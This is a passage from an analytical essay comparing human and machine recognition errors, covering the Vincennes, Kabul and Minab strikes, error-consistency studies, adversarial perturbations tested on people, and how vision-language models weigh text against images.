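Both crews see the same cue, weigh it correctly and do the arithmetic properly. Yet the misled crew's estimate of the probability that the aircraft is hostile is more than 270 times the other crew's, entirely because of what they believed beforehand. More evidence would eventually correct the misled crew, but slowly. A second independent cue of the same strength would lower its estimate to 36%. Getting below 1% would take five cues in all, and a crew with a few minutes to decide may never see that many.

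Real crews can do worse than this if they also handle the evidence badly, for example by counting a report twice. A crew might start at even odds and hear a report that triples the odds of an attack. If two officers repeat it and everyone treats their statements as independent, the odds rise to 9 to 1. If the crew had counted the report once, the odds would have been 3 to 1, and evidence that the aircraft was climbing would have lowered the probability of an attack to 43%.

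Another is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. If the misled crew mistakes the climb for a dive, and a dive is four times likelier from an attacker, the odds of an attack rise to 36 to 1, a probability of 97%. The false context has then counted twice, first in the starting odds and again in the reading of the display. The well-informed crew could misread the display in the same way and still put the chance of an attack at only 4%, so misreading one cue does relatively little harm to people who started with the right expectations.

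The figures are invented, and nobody in combat multiplies odds. Brains may not do anything like this either. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012) that such models can fit almost any behaviour if researchers are free to choose the starting odds afterwards. But the rule still helps in examining an accident, because it separates what people expected from what evidence reached them and how they read it. Three well-documented mistakes in war arose at different steps in this process.

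### The climbing airliner

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was firing on Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force shared with civilian airlines. The plane was an Airbus carrying 290 people to Dubai. About seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes shot it down, killing everyone on board.

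The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could check the crew's memories against data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system. According to the recordings, the airliner stayed inside its assigned airway, transmitted a civilian identification code and kept climbing from take-off until the missiles hit. But several people in the ship's combat centre remembered it descending and gaining speed as it approached. One of them had called out falling altitudes in the last moments before the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire.

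The false context had several sources, some of them reasonable. According to intelligence reports, Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas and might attack around the 4 July holiday. The ship was already in a gunfight, which made a supporting air attack believable. Rogers also knew the danger of hesitating, because an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark in the same waters a year earlier, killing 37 sailors.

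Then an operator reported that the aircraft was transmitting a military code associated with Iranian F-14s. The recordings contain no such signal from the airliner. The investigators thought the operator had probably left the code reader aimed at Bandar Abbas, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. After that report, people on the ship's internal circuit called the contact an F-14. A sailor checked the airline timetable but missed Flight 655, which had left 27 minutes late. The ship also radioed warnings, mostly on a military frequency that the airliner couldn't receive, and the lack of an answer seemed to be further evidence of an attack. Silence on that frequency was almost no evidence either way, because an airliner would have been silent too.

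Fogarty's report attributed the crew's claim that the climbing aircraft was descending to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit a story they already believe. This is an extreme form of confirmation bias, because the crew reported the opposite of the evidence rather than just giving it too little weight.

Kristen Dotterway's 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School offers a serious alternative to that diagnosis, based on the numbers that ships use to label radar contacts. The airliner's track was first numbered 4474. When the Vincennes and a nearby frigate merged their data, the system renumbered the track 4131 and later gave 4474 to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who typed in the old number would have read accurate, falling altitudes for the wrong aircraft. The displays made either mistake easier, because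 the large screens didn't show whether a contact was climbing or descending, and operators had to compare successive figures on a small readout. If Dotterway's explanation is right, the crew did not distort the evidence, and the system supplied one more piece of false context.

It's also unclear how much the altitude error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the report but concluded that the crew's mistakes had not been crucial to the decision to fire. The worked example gives his conclusion some support, because a crew that starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of an attack and reads the climb correctly still thinks it is probably facing an attacker.

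Other officers read the situation differently. David Carlson, captain of the frigate USS Sides, was following the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat, partly because it was not emitting a fighter's radar signals and F-14s were not known for attacking ships. He later wrote of his disbelief at what the Vincennes was doing. Even on the Vincennes, one officer called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Competent people with much of the same evidence could therefore either make this mistake or avoid it. But Rogers, unlike Carlson, was in the middle of a gunfight, and he had less than four minutes between hearing of the aircraft and deciding to shoot.

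### Eight hours of watching a white car

Lack of time can't explain the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 in the same way. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the gates of the city's airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack that might involve a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul. Drone crews and analysts picked one out near a building they associated with Islamic State and followed it for about eight hours.

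The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation. The drone video showed him making stops around the city, giving people lifts and loading containers into the car. The people watching believed he was preparing a bomb attack. When Ahmadi pulled into the courtyard of the family home, they fired a missile that killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children.

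Military officials at first defended the strike, partly by citing a large second explosion as evidence of a bomb in the car. On 10 September 2021, *The New York Times* reported that security camera footage from the aid group's office showed Ahmadi filling plastic containers with water to take home. Weapons experts who examined the scene for the newspaper found no sign of a second blast. The Pentagon admitted a week later that it had made a mistake.

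Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, then reviewed the strike and presented the findings that November. Said found no violation of the laws of war, and blamed "execution errors, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Said told reporters that the intelligence about a white Corolla had been sound, but that the crews had not found the right car.

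The watchers linked a true warning to the wrong vehicle, and this false context made ordinary behaviour look suspicious. Aid workers load containers and make stops all the time, so seeing them do so should hardly have changed the odds that one was a bomber. Suppose the watchers began with a 10% suspicion and saw one uninformative thing an hour for eight hours, but treated each as 1.5 times likelier to come from a bomber. The combined ratio is 1.5⁸, or about 26, which raises their suspicion from 10% to 74%. Watchers can therefore grow more confident over a long watch without learning anything, and the extra time makes the error worse.

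The Vincennes crew had recorded data showing the aircraft climbing, which contradicted their belief. The Kabul crews had very little evidence that plainly contradicted theirs until about two minutes before the launch, when the video showed a child in the courtyard, and nobody acted on it. In Said's view, the child was easy to miss in real time unless someone was looking for one, and people watching for a bomber had little reason to look for a child.

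### A school in the wrong database

The false context at Minab, in southern Iran, was in a database. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. The building stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been part of the base.

Satellite images recorded the building's change of use. Those examined by The New York Times (2026) show that it was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. They also show that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that it had three public entrances, blue and pink walls, and a sports field painted on the asphalt. Murals first appear on the outer walls in images from 2018, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

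Officials told the Times in March that officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had created the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, which still labelled the school as a military target. It is less clear exactly what the officers thought they were hitting. Most accounts mention the naval base, but one person familiar with the strike told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that someone had identified the building as a factory, and another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area.

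The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no connection to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform also contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency".

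This makes Minab different from the shooting down of Flight 655. As far as the published accounts show, nobody looked at a painted playground and mistook it for a naval base. The evidence that would have corrected the mistake existed, but the people choosing targets apparently never combined it with the record. A few signs would have been enough. Suppose they had been 99% sure the building was military, and had then seen three independent signs that were each 20 times more likely at a school than at a military building. The odds that it was military would have dropped from 99:1 to 99:8,000, or a probability of about 1%.

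Mistakes like this are older than AI. The Times compares Minab with the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three people. The CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified it. When each group assumes that another has checked a bad record, the record can seem more reliable each time it is passed on, as the repeated report did in the worked example.

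How much AI contributed at Minab is still in dispute. American forces used the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines data from satellites, drones, intercepted signals and other sources. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains that commanders can use it to generate lists of targets by type and rank them by importance within minutes. In March, officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and blamed a common kind of human mistake.

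Later reports give Maven a larger role. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that the system had recommended the school's site as a target for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's investigation, adds that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes and that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site beforehand. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision, but this is his opinion, not an official finding.

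These accounts don't necessarily conflict. A false label could have come from human neglect and passed through Maven into a list of recommendations, where staff gave it more weight because they trusted the system. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla takes roughly this view, blaming both AI's use of old data and the people who didn't check it against recent satellite images. It is harder to establish whether a slower process without Maven would have caught the error. Belgrade is a reason to doubt it, although the pace at Minab was far higher, with more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours.

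If the reports are right, the error at Minab was humanlike rather than alien, even if AI contributed to it. The system seems to have relied on a false record that would also have misled a person with no other information. No published account describes an image classifier mistaking the school for a base. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He warned that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error.

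The official findings could change all of this. Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that officials planned to delay publication only until after the midterm elections of 3 November, but the Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's article came out. Without them, the account of the outdated record rests heavily on anonymous officials. President Trump has not even accepted that the missiles were American. "I don't think it was us," he said in June, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026).

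The death toll also varies by source. Iranian officials initially said at least 175 people had died, the Times reported in March. The New Arab, citing Iranian state media, reports that 168 children and 14 teachers died. In April the Minab prosecutor lowered an earlier total of 168 to 156, including 120 students and an unborn child. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian harm, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. A UN fact-finding mission gives the same two figures, according to EconoTimes. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. People can understand how an outdated record leads to a terrible mistake without excusing anyone for leaving it uncorrected.

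### Missing what is plainly there

People also make errors without being misled by false context. They overlook large, obvious things because they are busy with something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, which Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris published in 1999 as *Gorillas in Our Midst*, people watched a video and counted the passes between basketball players. About half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

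Experts do this too, even with the kind of image they work with every day. For *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths. They had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average growth, to some of the images. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, though eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. They missed it because they were looking for something else, not because anyone had given them false information about the scans. The missed child in the Kabul video may be partly an error of this kind.

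A classifier wouldn't make quite the same mistake, because it runs the same calculation over the whole image whatever else is happening, although it may have no category for a gorilla. People who see the gorilla at once because they have no task often can't believe that anyone could miss it. The radiologists' error is humanlike in that competent people make it, but others don't understand it until someone explains how attention works.

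Some mistakes in combat look even stranger. In December 2001, an American air controller in Afghanistan called in a 2,000-pound bomb on his own position, killing three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies. The error seemed as absurd as labelling a turtle a rifle, but it became an ordinary one once investigators knew what had been on the screen of his GPS receiver. *The Washington Post* reported the following March that he had just changed the receiver's battery. When the device came back on, it displayed its own location instead of the target's, and the controller, who didn't know it would do this, read out those coordinates.

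## Do people and machines fail on the same images?

If classifiers rely on texture, background and faint patterns while people rely on shape and expectation, their mistakes should mostly fall on different images. Vision researchers have tested this by showing people and networks the same images and recording which ones each gets wrong. These experiments compare recognition alone, because the researchers don't give participants the kind of misleading context that mattered so much in Kabul and on the Vincennes.

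### Equal scores, different mistakes

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether an analyst and a classifier fail on the same images. If each labels 90 out of 100 aerial images correctly, they may have missed the same ten, and then the classifier can't alert the analyst to any mistakes. They may also have missed no images in common, in which case at least one of them was right about every image.

Error consistency tells these cases apart, because it compares how often two observers agree with how often they would agree by luck.

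Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong, even when their wrong answers differ. If their accuracies are p and q, luck alone would produce this much agreement:

expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose an analyst is right on 90% of images and a classifier on 80%. By chance, both would be right on 72% of images and both wrong on 2%, so the expected agreement is 74%. If they actually agree on 80%, the score is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.23. In a batch of 100 images, the analyst would get ten wrong and the classifier 20, with five of those errors on the same images instead of the two expected by chance.

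This pair could score at most 0.62, below the maximum of 1. Even if the classifier missed every image that the analyst missed, it would also miss ten others, so the two would agree on at most 90% of the images. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, point out that many published comparisons pair people with networks of very different accuracy, which keeps the scores low whatever errors they make. If one observer makes no mistakes and the other makes some, the score is always zero.

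Klein and colleagues also explain the score in terms of copying. When two observers are equally accurate, the score is the share of images on which one would have to copy the other's result, while working independently on the rest, to produce the same overlap. Copying on half the images, for example, would give a score of 0.5. The measure is noisy, and in their simulations a test with 400 images still left an uncertainty range about 0.2 wide. They recommend using at least 1,000 images, hard enough that observers get about three-quarters of them right.

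### Networks that fail alike

*Beyond accuracy*, the 2020 study that proposed the measure for comparing people with networks, tested 16 standard image classifiers against ten people. The pictures were line drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin described earlier. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second and picked one of 16 categories.

On the 1,280 cue-conflict images, the average score was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. The study also included CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system that then led a benchmark for brain-like vision. CORnet-S scored 0.711 with ResNet-50 but 0.066 with people, slightly below the 0.080 that AlexNet, a much simpler network from 2012, scored with people. Copying some of the brain's structure apparently did not make CORnet-S's errors more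 human.

If every observer were right on 80% of images, a second observer would, by chance alone, miss 20% of the images that the first one missed. That share rises to 25% with a score of 0.068, 46% with 0.331, and 77% with 0.711.

In all three experiments, the networks' errors overlapped with one another more than people's errors did. The highest score, 0.793, was between two networks of different design, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. This is further evidence that installing several different networks may not prevent common-mode failure.

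A large gap in accuracy limits how high the scores between people and networks can be, so low scores need careful interpretation. An observer who is right 80% of the time and one who is right 20% of the time can't score above 0.12, however similar their errors are. People judge cue-conflict images mostly by shape and ordinary networks mostly by texture, so if shape counts as the right answer, the networks will be wrong far more often. The gap was smaller on silhouettes, where people averaged 75% and networks 54%, which would allow a score of up to about 0.56. Networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs made somewhat more humanlike errors on silhouettes, but not on line drawings, where the scores with people stayed close to zero.

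In a much larger follow-up a year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures and tested 52 models on the same images. The best models were now at least as accurate as people on most of the sets.

On five of the seventeen image sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures), the more accurate a model was, the more its errors matched people's. On the other twelve, which included images with added noise, low contrast, false colours or rotation, more accurate models made errors no more like people's.

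The formula may account for part of this split. On the five sets, people were still more accurate than the models, so a better model was also closer to people in accuracy, which raises the highest score it can reach. On the twelve, models were already more accurate than people, so further improvement could only widen the gap. As Klein and colleagues note, a model can then look less human just because it makes fewer mistakes.

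The kind of training data mattered as well as the amount. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, made errors on sketches that were closer to people's than to those of most other models. Another model, trained on 300 million images, was more accurate than people overall but scored poorly on error consistency. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that networks resemble one another because they learn the same shortcuts from the same pictures. In support, they found that two networks of the same design trained on very different pictures made less similar errors than two networks of different designs trained on the same pictures.

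Klein and colleagues recalculated these results with proper uncertainty ranges and still found a gap between people and machines, but most differences between individual models were too uncertain to confirm. Every model's range overlapped with its neighbours' in the ranking, so a supplier would need far more data than these tests provide to show that its classifier is slightly more humanlike than a rival's.

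Models trained on billions of internet pictures have probably seen plenty of blur and noise, which makes the older tests too easy for them. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that rarely occur online. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of smaller photographs, and another covers it with patches cut from other images. Nineteen people gave 11,400 answers, this time with two and a half seconds to look at each picture.

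The best model and the best person did about equally well on three of the distortions, and the model did far better on the other three. Yet error consistency between people and models ranged only from 0 to 0.4, much as it had for older models. Li and colleagues think that the newer models combine many cues, probably including the background, and so no longer depend on a single cue that a distortion can remove. If so, a model can recognise objects differently from people and also be more reliable, at least on pictures like these. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the newest systems may do better.

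### Matching the difficulty

Many of these comparisons average over mild and severe distortions, which is a problem because when an image is so degraded that everyone guesses, people's errors have no pattern for a machine to match. The highest levels of blur and noise may also differ greatly in how hard they are for people.

Xu and colleagues dealt with this in March 2026 by ranking distortions according to how much they hurt human performance. They used existing data, from 14 of the 17 sets in the 2021 study, so their work is a new analysis and not an independent replication. For each distortion at each strength, they converted every person's accuracy a into log-odds, L = ln(a / (1 − a)), and compared the average with the average for undistorted pictures:

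difficulty score = (average L, distorted − average L, undistorted) / spread of L, undistorted

Log-odds magnify differences in accuracy near 100%, where a small drop can double the number of errors. Suppose people average 90% on clean pictures, so L is 2.2, with a spread of 0.3 between people. A blur that reduces their accuracy to 70% lowers L to 0.85, which gives a difficulty score of −4.5. Any other distortion that reduces accuracy to 70% gets about the same score, however different the pictures look.

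A statistical procedure then sorted the conditions into four groups by difficulty. In the easiest group, people did about as well as on clean pictures. The next two groups were moderately and severely difficult. In the last group, people did no better than guessing, and Xu and colleagues left it out when they ranked the models.

They also added a stricter measure, misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers give the *same* wrong answer on pictures they both got wrong, compared with chance. Error consistency doesn't take into account which wrong answer an observer gives, so a person who calls a blurred truck a car and a model that calls it a fish count as agreeing.

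At moderate difficulty, people tended to miss the same pictures and often made the same mistake. These pictures contain what Xu and colleagues call a "false lead", something that leads several people to the same wrong answer. Some of these false leads produced the same errors in models. At severe difficulty, people's errors differed more from person to person. With very low contrast, for example, people still largely agreed about which pictures were too hard, but hardly at all about what to call them. An error is therefore easiest to describe as humanlike at moderate difficulty, because on a badly degraded image there may be no typical human mistake to compare it with.

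The 31 models belonged to three families. Convolutional networks, the older type, pass small filters over the image and build up from local detail. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and can relate any patch to any other from the start. The third family, which included versions of CLIP and a model called BLIP, learned from pictures and text together. Xu and colleagues call these vision-language models, although CLIP can only match pictures with captions and can't describe or reason about a scene.

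Each model's rank depended on its similarity to people, divided by the similarity of people to each other on the same distortion. Vision-language models were the most humanlike overall. At moderate difficulty, they and the convolutional networks were more humanlike than the transformers, even though transformers were usually more accurate on clean pictures. At severe difficulty, transformers were as humanlike as the vision-language models, and convolutional networks were less so. Under heavy blur or noise, the error consistency between convolutional networks and people dropped almost to zero. Someone who had worked with such a classifier only in good conditions might find its mistakes understandable, and would have little warning that this would change in bad conditions.

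People's errors matched each other's far more closely than any model's errors matched theirs, so one person's mistake on a picture was a better guide to whether another person would misclassify it than any model's answer was.

This is probably the best available account of where human and machine errors diverge, but some of its details are uncertain. Only four people saw each condition, so the human baseline is weak. Most of the models without language training learned from ImageNet's roughly one million photographs, while CLIP learned from hundreds of millions or more, so its advantage may have come from the extra pictures rather than the text. CLIP and BLIP also date from 2021 and 2022 and are far simpler than current systems. Xu and colleagues argue that humanlike errors make a model more predictable and its failures more acceptable. That's plausible, but they measured only which pictures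 people and models got wrong, and didn't ask anyone to predict a model's mistakes or judge how acceptable they were.

### Do faint changes sway people too?

Blur and noise make images harder for both people and machines to recognise. It is less clear whether people respond, at normal strength, to the adversarial perturbations discussed earlier. These seem to be a weakness only of machines, since people usually can't see why they should matter, but Menn and colleagues found recognisable shapes in perturbations after averaging and amplifying them.

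Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether images altered to fool machines also mislead people who have very little time to look. They gave some of their ten networks an extra stage that blurred the image much as the eye does away from the centre of gaze, then computed perturbations that fooled all ten at once. The perturbations changed brightness by up to 32 of 256 levels, which people could notice but which did not hide the object. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flashes of random pattern, and chose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

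Any clutter might make a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also showed people pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down. This preserved its strength and general look but broke its match with the object underneath. Upside-down perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. People made more mistakes with upright perturbations than with upside-down ones, with strong evidence for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbages, and borderline evidence for spiders and snakes.

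In another condition, neither answer was right. Participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They picked the category the perturbation targeted more often than the other, which poorer picture quality can't easily explain.

When people had as long as they liked, the perturbations generally didn't fool them. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. The brain has many connections that feed information back from later stages of vision to earlier ones, and with enough time these may correct the error. Alternatively, people with plenty of time may still be vulnerable, but to different perturbations from those computed for networks without such connections.

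*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit and used much fainter changes, from 2 to 16 levels. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The paper also reports a brief-viewing experiment, but it has the same numbers of participants as the 2018 study, so it is probably the same data and not a second confirmation.

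The most convincing of the three relied on pictures that showed neither of the categories in question. For example, two copies of a photograph of an omelette might be perturbed towards different animals. Participants were sometimes asked which copy looked more like one animal, and sometimes which looked more like the other. Their preference shifted with the question, so they weren't simply picking the sharper or less distorted copy.

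On average, people chose the copy that the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than they would have by guessing. Even the smallest change, of two levels, had a measurable effect, with people choosing that copy 52% of the time. Given the same kind of choice, a network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

People respond to at least some of the patterns that mislead classifiers, though very weakly. A slight preference between two altered pictures of an omelette is a much smaller effect than mistaking an omelette for a cat. When participants had to name altered pictures shown one at a time, they made relatively few errors, even with changes of 16 levels. These results make the cause of such machine errors look less alien, because the patterns carry some information that people also use. But a person with time to look would still rarely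 make the same mistakes.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) got a far stronger effect by generating the perturbations with networks trained to resist small attacks. These networks ignore many of the patterns that fool an ordinary network, so an attack has to change something more substantial in the image. They showed 119 people each resulting image for a fifth of a second, with nine animal categories to choose from.

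With the largest change in the researchers' main range, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. Changes of the same size from an ordinary network had very little effect. When the researchers targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The researchers could start from almost any image, including pure noise, and get people to name the target more than half the time. Giving people between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference to how often the changes disrupted their answers.

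Gaziv and colleagues measured the size of these changes as the straight-line distance between two pictures, treating each picture as a list of 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart on this scale, and the changes were at most 30. Spread evenly, a change of 30 would shift every colour value by 30 / √150,528, or 0.077, about 20 of 256 levels. That is much larger than any change in the unlimited-viewing experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, and not really faint. Still, people can ignore *random* noise of the same total size, so the direction of the change matters for them too, as it did for the simple classifier that separated tanks from trucks.

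### Has anyone really fooled a person?

Whether people have adversarial examples depends partly on how strict the definition is. In the classic machine case, the change is almost invisible and the network has all the information it needs, yet it gives a clearly wrong answer with high confidence. None of the three human studies has all of these features. In the 2018 study, people could see the change and had almost no time. The 2023 study without a time limit used faint changes but found only a slight bias. In the study that used resistant networks, people misnamed many pictures, but the changes were much bigger.

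The large changes make it hard to tell whether researchers have fooled people or have turned the picture into a picture of something else, a problem Elsayed and colleagues had already raised. They relied on the judgment of people with unlimited time, who still saw a cat. That test stops working once people with plenty of time also see a frog. Knowing that the picture began as a photograph of a dog doesn't settle the matter, because if a painter turned a portrait of a dog into a frog, people who then called it a frog wouldn't have been tricked.

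Buckner's puzzle about doctored pictures arises here too, but a truck with a pattern painted on its roof is still a truck. An analyst who sees a hut because of the pattern is wrong, even if the mistake is reasonable. Armies have long used camouflage to cause such errors, though they have designed it from experience rather than by calculating its effect on a model of human vision.

In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), who had both worked on the error-consistency studies, question how much networks and people have in common. They call networks "promising—but not yet adequate" models of how people recognise objects at a glance. They think a good model should match both people's accuracy and their errors on individual images, and help explain how recognition works.

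On that reading, adversarial examples for people look very unlikely, in the sense of faint changes to an image that make someone confidently misname a familiar object even with time to look. If networks and people recognise things in different ways, a weakness found in a network is poor evidence of a weakness in people. The small bias in the unlimited-viewing experiments fits this position well, since it shows that people are somewhat sensitive to the changes but that their recognition does not collapse.

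The results from resistant networks suggest that earlier attempts to fool people failed in large part because of the networks used, and that researchers might find smaller changes that fool people by using better models of human vision. But resistance to attack doesn't make a network humanlike in every way. In the 2021 comparison, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained to resist perturbations performed worse on images with ordinary damage, and that turning a picture on its side cut their accuracy by 50%.

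The evidence so far suggests that people share some of the sensitivities behind adversarial examples, but nobody has shown that an almost invisible change can make a person see a bus as a rocket launcher when they have time to look. Such changes may exist undiscovered.

### What would a fair test look like?

The choice of test pictures can determine the result of a comparison in advance. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* retraces a case in which this happened.

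In 2016, Shimon Ullman and colleagues gradually cropped photographs or reduced their resolution until most people could no longer name the object. The last small reduction often caused a sharp drop in recognition. If 90% of people recognised the image before that reduction and 20% recognised it after, the "recognition gap" was 0.7. The gap averaged 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the computer vision programs of the time. The researchers concluded that human vision uses features that the programs lacked.

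But they had used people to find the crops, so the pictures were at the point where human recognition breaks down. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a later study that used a network to choose the crops and found the reverse, a fairly large gap for the network and a small one for people. The same caution applies to the photographs of dragonflies and other familiar things that Hendrycks and colleagues collected because a network had got them wrong. If the photographs had been collected because people got them wrong, people would seem to be the ones making strange errors.

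Geirhos and colleagues showed people each picture for only a fifth of a second because most networks process an image in a single pass, and longer viewing would let people use the brain's feedback connections. This limit is sensible for comparing the two mechanisms, but they acknowledge that people might do better with more time. It poorly matches the conditions of an analyst who can replay a drone video, though perhaps it reasonably matches those of a gunner who glimpses a vehicle between buildings.

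These studies mostly tested students, colleagues or online volunteers on pictures of cats, chairs and boats. None tested trained analysts on aerial or radar images. Experts might agree with each other more than volunteers do because they have learned the same recognition features, and a classifier trained on military images might learn different shortcuts. The general finding that networks and people often miss different pictures will probably hold for military images, but the exact scores probably won't.

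The search for weaknesses is the hardest part of the comparison to equalise between people and machines. An attacker with a copy of a network can calculate in one operation how a tiny change to each of its 150,528 input values would affect the answer. Gaziv and colleagues repeated that step between 200 and 2,000 times for each picture. Nobody can do the same calculation for a human brain. An experimenter who changed one value at a time and waited two seconds for each answer would need 84 hours for a single step, and about 19 years without a break for 2,000 steps. Even then, making one dot slightly brighter would almost never change the person's answer. Some attacks need only the network's answers, but testing a million guesses on a person at two seconds each would take 23 days without a break, and the person would tire and memorise the picture long before the end.

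Researchers therefore find image changes that disrupt networks and try them on people, which can miss any weakness that only people have. Gaziv and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower limit on how easily people can be disrupted. They also compared people with a second network of the same type as the one used to compute the changes, so that the attacker had no direct access to either. It took changes about twice as large to disrupt people as much as that network. This difference is much smaller than the one between people and ordinary networks, and the comparison is fairer, though the second network still resembled the first much more than any person does.

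Unequal access to brains and classifiers spoils the comparison for a scientist who wants to know whether brains have hidden weaknesses, and it is also part of the danger for an army. An enemy who captures a drone may be able to copy its classifier and test millions of patterns against it in private, which they can't do with an analyst's visual system. A pattern that works will probably work on every drone running the same software. People's errors aren't completely independent either, since Veerabadran and colleagues found that some altered pictures swayed separate groups of people in the same direction.

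## Do models that interpret whole scenes fail more like people?

A plain classifier receives only an image, so a false warning can't mislead it. A vision-language model also takes in text and answers in words. That makes it more useful to an analyst, but a false warning in the text could lead it to make mistakes much like those of the Vincennes crew and the watchers in Kabul.

### Weighing words against pictures

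A typical vision-language model has two main parts, a vision encoder and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. The language model processes those numbers together with the words of the prompt, then produces its answer one word or part of a word at a time. It picks each one with the same kind of probability formula that a classifier uses to choose a label.

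A vision-language model can answer "combine harvester", unlike the classifier that had to call one a tank, a truck or a car. It has also learned from text that harvesters work in fields and armies move in convoys, and it can use this knowledge to fill in what a blurred image leaves out. If the knowledge leads to a false expectation about the scene, the model fills the gap with something that isn't there.

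Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, collected 2,765 questions for which a passage of text and an image supported different answers, and measured how four openly available models handled them. For example, the passage might describe a grey sky while the photograph showed a blue one. They gradually blurred the images and, separately, replaced more and more of the words with random ones. Blurring the image moved the models towards the answer in the text, and replacing words moved them towards the answer in the image.

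A simple sum predicted most of this behaviour:

preference = (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence) + prior preference

Every quantity except the weights is in log-odds, so this is Bayes' rule from the ship's crew example, with addition in place of multiplication. The weights allow for a model that systematically relies more on words or on pictures.

Suppose a drone image shows a bus and a written report says there is a rocket launcher on the road. The report contributes +2 in favour of "rocket launcher", the image contributes −3, both weights are 1 and there is no prior preference. The total is −1, which gives "rocket launcher" a probability of 27%. If haze halves the evidence from the image while the report stays the same, the total becomes +0.5 and the probability rises to 62%.

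Barua and colleagues set the weights using cases with at most one damaged source, then predicted cases in which both were damaged. The weighted sum accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in three models' preferences and 69% in the fourth's. A rule that followed only the stronger source did much worse. Psychologists have found that people combine sight and sound in a similar way, giving less weight to whichever is less reliable, so the models resemble people in more than their answers. But the experiment counted neither answer as correct, so it shows which source the models favor, not how often they are wrong.

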